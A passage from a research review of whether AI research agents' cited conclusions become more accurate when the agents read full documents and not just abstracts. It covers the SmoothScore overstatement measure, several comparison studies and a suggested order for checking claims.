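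An auditor can't take these rates from a test of a different task, such as RIDAR's test on research violations. The rates may also differ between types of claim, because a missing dropout figure is easier to recognize than a reworded caveat. The auditor should therefore correct each type separately.

The safest approach is for people to label a random sample of claims from the same reports being audited. The sample needs to include claims the model did not flag, because recall depends on the cases it missed, and it needs to be large enough to estimate recall reasonably precisely. In the invented audit, a recall of 50% would raise the estimate from 320 claims to 384, while a recall of 70% would lower it to 274. The final interval should include the uncertainty in recall as well as the variation between reports.

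## Whether reading the full text makes reports more accurate

Counting the claims an agent wrote without reading the text needed to support them is useful to readers only if those claims are less accurate than the others. Nobody appears to have tested this for individual claims. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers gave two models the full text of the documents the models had cited, then checked whether their conclusions improved.

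### Scoring how far a conclusion outruns its sources

Singha Roy and colleagues, who ran the experiment, were studying a fault they call smoothing. A report smooths its evidence when it turns mixed or conditional findings into a firmer or broader conclusion than they justify. A support check can miss this, because each citation may support part of the conclusion.

The conclusion of one of Luna's reports was that building images from word-like tokens looked more promising than diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion. In one cited paper, human raters preferred Emu3, a token-based model, to SDXL, a diffusion model, but a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an image benchmark. An agent that had seen only the human ratings would have no reason to qualify its conclusion.

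The researchers' measure, SmoothScore, takes four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any hedges.
2. It searches the full text of every cited document for evidence that supports each conclusion, and separately for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. It groups the evidence by topic.
4. GPT-5 decides how much the conclusion would have to change to match the evidence, and gives it a score.

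| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change an important part, such as the scope or degree of certainty |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

A score of 3 or more means that an important qualification is missing.

Two of the study's authors scored 73 claims by hand. GPT-5's score was within one point of the first annotator's on 93% of the claims and identical on 56%. The two annotators agreed with each other about as often (96% within one point, 58% identical). But of the claims GPT-5 scored 3 or higher, the first annotator scored only 62% that high. GPT-5 was also harsher than this annotator on DR Tulu and Gemini Deep Research, and more lenient on Luna. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing one model under different conditions than for comparing different systems.

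### Giving agents the documents they cited

The experiment used 61 ResearcherBench questions. Luna and Sonnet 5 first wrote reports with web search. The researchers then gave each model the full text of the documents its own report had cited, switched off search and had it write a new report.

They also ran both versions with added instructions for the model to state the conditions under which a result held, disclose disagreements between sources, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only when the sources clearly justified it.

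| Condition | Luna: mean score | Luna: 3 or more | Sonnet 5: mean score | Sonnet 5: 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.95 | 29% | 2.54 | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 1.88 | 26% | 2.23 | 44% |
| Full documents | 1.80 | 23% | 2.38 | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 1.52 | 12% | 1.78 | 25% |

The documents alone lowered each model's mean by only about 0.15 points, and the 95% intervals with and without them overlap. Combining the documents with the instructions lowered Luna's mean by 0.43, about twice the sum of the two separate effects (0.22), and Sonnet 5's by 0.76, compared with a sum of 0.47. A plausible explanation is that the instructions made the models look for qualifications, and the full documents contained them.

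Sonnet 5 improved more with the instructions than with the documents. Its encrypted search results may already have contained much of the text.

One question required comparing LIMO and s1, two papers on training models to reason. With web search, Luna concluded that LIMO "appears stronger in broad benchmark performance", which scored 4. With the full documents, it reported LIMO's higher scores but added that the two studies had evaluated their models differently, so the comparison was not controlled. This scored 1. Evaluation details are usually in the body of a paper, so an agent working from abstracts would miss this kind of qualification. Fuller access improved the average score but did not improve every claim. With both the documents and the instructions, Luna called LIMO the "more explanatory and curation-focused paper", which scored 3.

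The experiment is good evidence that access to full documents can make conclusions more cautious, especially when the agent has instructions to be careful. It has several limits as a test of reading:

- With search switched off, the models did not have to find documents or decide which ones to open. An agent that reads more during a normal run may have to search less.
- The prompt for the full-document reports told the models to use only those documents, while the web search prompt had no such restriction. Some of the improvement may come from keeping model memory out of the report.
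- The reports written from full documents were 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as the originals, which left more room for caveats. They contained slightly fewer main conclusions.
- SmoothScore covers only main conclusions, and its instructions tell the extracting model to skip individual supporting findings. A report could improve its score and still misstate a method, an effect size or a dropout rate.

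A second test by the same researchers used a different measure. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their original ResearcherBench reports without searching, and GPT-5 scored the results against the benchmark's expert-written criteria:

| Text supplied for the revision | Luna: gain in score | Sonnet 5: gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Full cited documents | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| Evidence extracted for SmoothScore | 4.4 | 12.0 |

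The original reports had scored 68.3 and 64.4. Supplying the full documents clearly helped, but supplying only the extracted evidence, a tenth to a fifth of the text, helped at least as much. The models that wrote the reports did not need every page, but another model had to go through the full documents to extract that evidence, including passages that counted against each conclusion.

Comparing systems by how often they open the links they cite is a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. The systems also use different models and tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reading. On ResearcherBench, QUEST opened most of the links it cited and DR Tulu opened almost none, yet their mean scores were close (2.50 and 2.57). Claude Opus 5.5, which also opened very few, did slightly better than both, at 2.36.

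### Tasks where more text made little difference

*Affinage* directly compares abstracts with full papers. Its gene-summarizing system uses one model to extract experimental findings from papers and another to turn those findings into a short description. The system normally reads only abstracts, but for a test on 100 genes, the researchers also gave it every full paper they could retrieve, about 46% of those it cited.

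Reading the full text raised the number of findings from 925 to 1,075 (16.2%) across the 76 genes for which both the full-text and abstract versions produced a substantive description. The reading stage used about 15 times as many tokens. In pairwise comparisons of the descriptions, a judging model chose the full-text version 20 times and the abstract version 24 times, with 33 ties.

This is evidence against a large benefit for that task, but it can't rule out a modest one. If the 44 decided pairs are treated as a random sample, the full-text version's true share of wins could be from about 31% to 60%. More than half the papers were unavailable in full, so the "full-text" version still relied heavily on abstracts. The system's rules also ban hedging from the descriptions and put uncertainty in a separate record of open questions, so a caveat found in a full paper could not have improved the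 wording that the judge compared.

In *Abstracts or full text?*, Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026) had two small models write plain-language summaries of biomedical papers. Summaries based on abstracts had better combined scores for readability, factual consistency and similarity to human-written summaries than those based on full text. In one of the two journal collections, articles averaged 14,046 tokens and their abstracts 217. Models with about a billion parameters may perform poorly on inputs that long, so the result may not apply to the much larger models in research agents. The study also used only automatic scores.

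Reading more also made little difference when the task was to find papers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced their projects, or could have done so. They then tested whether search agents could find those papers. In one comparison, a GPT-4.1 agent worked on 50 questions about a project's central problem and 50 about a particular subfield, with different rules about how much of each paper it could read. The table gives recall at 20, the share of the credited papers that appeared in the agent's top 20 results:

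| What the agent could read | Central questions | Subfield questions |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Abstract and introduction | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Abstract and methods | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Full paper | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Sections chosen by the agent | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Two other rules, which added the bibliography, gave similar results. No rule changed recall by more than 0.04. The search engine alone did as well as the agent on the central questions (0.35) and better on the subfield questions (0.55). Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent's main difficulty was knowing what to search for rather than understanding the papers it had found.

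Under the "full paper" rule, each read stopped at 12,000 characters, about 41% of the body for the median paper, so an access audit would label most of these reads "part of the body". Reading and searching also shared a limit of five rounds, so an agent that read more could have had fewer chances to search.

For questions with one short answer, a well-chosen extract can lead to more accurate answers than a long page. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds relevant passages of up to 1,024 tokens and returns only the part of each that best matches the query. Each extract is roughly 100 tokens (about 75 words), and the agent can ask for the surrounding text. With three models and three sets of questions, agents answered more accurately using this tool than using either of two sets of tools that open or summarize whole documents. Vuong and colleagues did not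 test long reports.

*DeepXiv-SDK* (2026) reports a similar advantage on 47 questions that required evidence from research papers. Agents that looked at a paper's basic details and then opened selected sections gave better answers and used fewer tokens than agents that fetched full texts. The two groups also searched differently, so selective reading may not account for the whole improvement.

More retrieval may even make reports less accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that the accuracy of cited claims fell by about 42% on average as two models' tool calls rose from 2 to 150, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The paper suggests that the models had too much information to combine accurately. Agents that search for longer may also attempt more detailed claims, which are easier to get wrong.

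### Why the results depend on the task

The tasks in these studies need different parts of a paper, so the results conflict less than they seem to. An abstract is often enough to find a paper or summarize its main point. A question with a single answer may need only one sentence from the paper, and the rest is a distraction once the agent has found it.

An agent that draws a conclusion from several papers also has to know whether the studies used comparable methods, where each result held and which findings count against the conclusion. Abstracts often omit this information, and a search for supporting evidence may not return the passages against the conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues found a benefit from full documents in this kind of task.

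Claims about methods, effect sizes and caveats have been tested the least, and none of these experiments compared the accuracy of such claims at different access levels. It is still reasonable to expect a large difference when the abstract omits the detail, because an agent without the relevant passage may have to guess. Reading the full paper may not improve accuracy when the abstract already states the detail correctly.

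### What an access label is worth as a warning

The document experiment gives a rough idea of how well a low access level predicts an overstated conclusion. Without the added instructions, Luna's conclusions scored 3 or more about 1.3 times as often in the web search reports as in the full-document reports, and Sonnet 5's did so 1.2 times as often. With the instructions, the ratios were 2.1 and 1.8. These ratios are only a rough guide to how well a label on one claim would predict overstatement, because they compare whole reports and the models had opened a few of their sources in the web search version.

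Suppose an auditor has 100 conclusions from Luna, half written from search results and half from full documents. At the rates without instructions, about 15 of the first 50 and 12 of the second 50 would lack an important qualification. A reader who checked only the 50 written from search results would find 15 of the 27 problems, hardly more than they would find by checking 50 at random. With the instructions, the same reader would find about 13 of 19. The label is more useful for agents that use the text they receive well.

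A cited claim is probably less reliable when the agent had no source at all than when it read only part of one. In Sun and Peng's tests on magnetic materials, abstracts contradicted a model's citations more than twice as often when it worked from memory as when it could search.

An access label is most useful when the reader compares it with what the claim needs. A sensible order for checking would be:

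1. Claims that cite a source from which the agent received no text, or only the title.
2. Claims about methods, subgroups, harms, dropout or limitations, if the agent had only a snippet or abstract that does not contain the detail. Claims that a paper omitted something also belong here.
3. Comparisons and broad conclusions based on several sources that the agent saw only as snippets or abstracts.
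4. Headline results taken from an abstract.

A reader should check a claim earlier if an important decision depends on it. In the melatonin example, the reader would check the 31% dropout rate before the 4.2-point effect, because the abstract contains only the effect. The dropout rate is correct, so the label would have led the reader to check a true claim. That is acceptable, because the reader could not have known the claim was true without looking at the paper.

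A claim labelled "full text" can still be inaccurate. When the models had complete documents but no special instructions, 23% of Luna's conclusions and 51% of Sonnet 5's lacked an important qualification. In the AI-Q system, Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the mistakes in final reports to the orchestrator, the model that writes the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's mistakes were statements that its inputs did not fully support, and the rest were citation mistakes. More reading by the other agents would not necessarily have prevented the orchestrator's mistakes.

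An agent can also take an overconfident statement from the body of the paper. Thelwall's study rated how strongly authors state their main result, and the conclusions section sometimes scored even higher than the abstract. An agent that has the whole paper but relies on its last few paragraphs may therefore miss the more cautious wording in the discussion.

When an agent had access to the full text, the wording of its claims is a better guide to which ones need checking. Singha Roy and colleagues found that smoothing was more pronounced when the agent was asked to choose between two approaches or give an overview of a topic. Typical warning signs were phrases such as "the best approach" and "definitively proves", and conclusions that applied a result from one experiment to a whole field.
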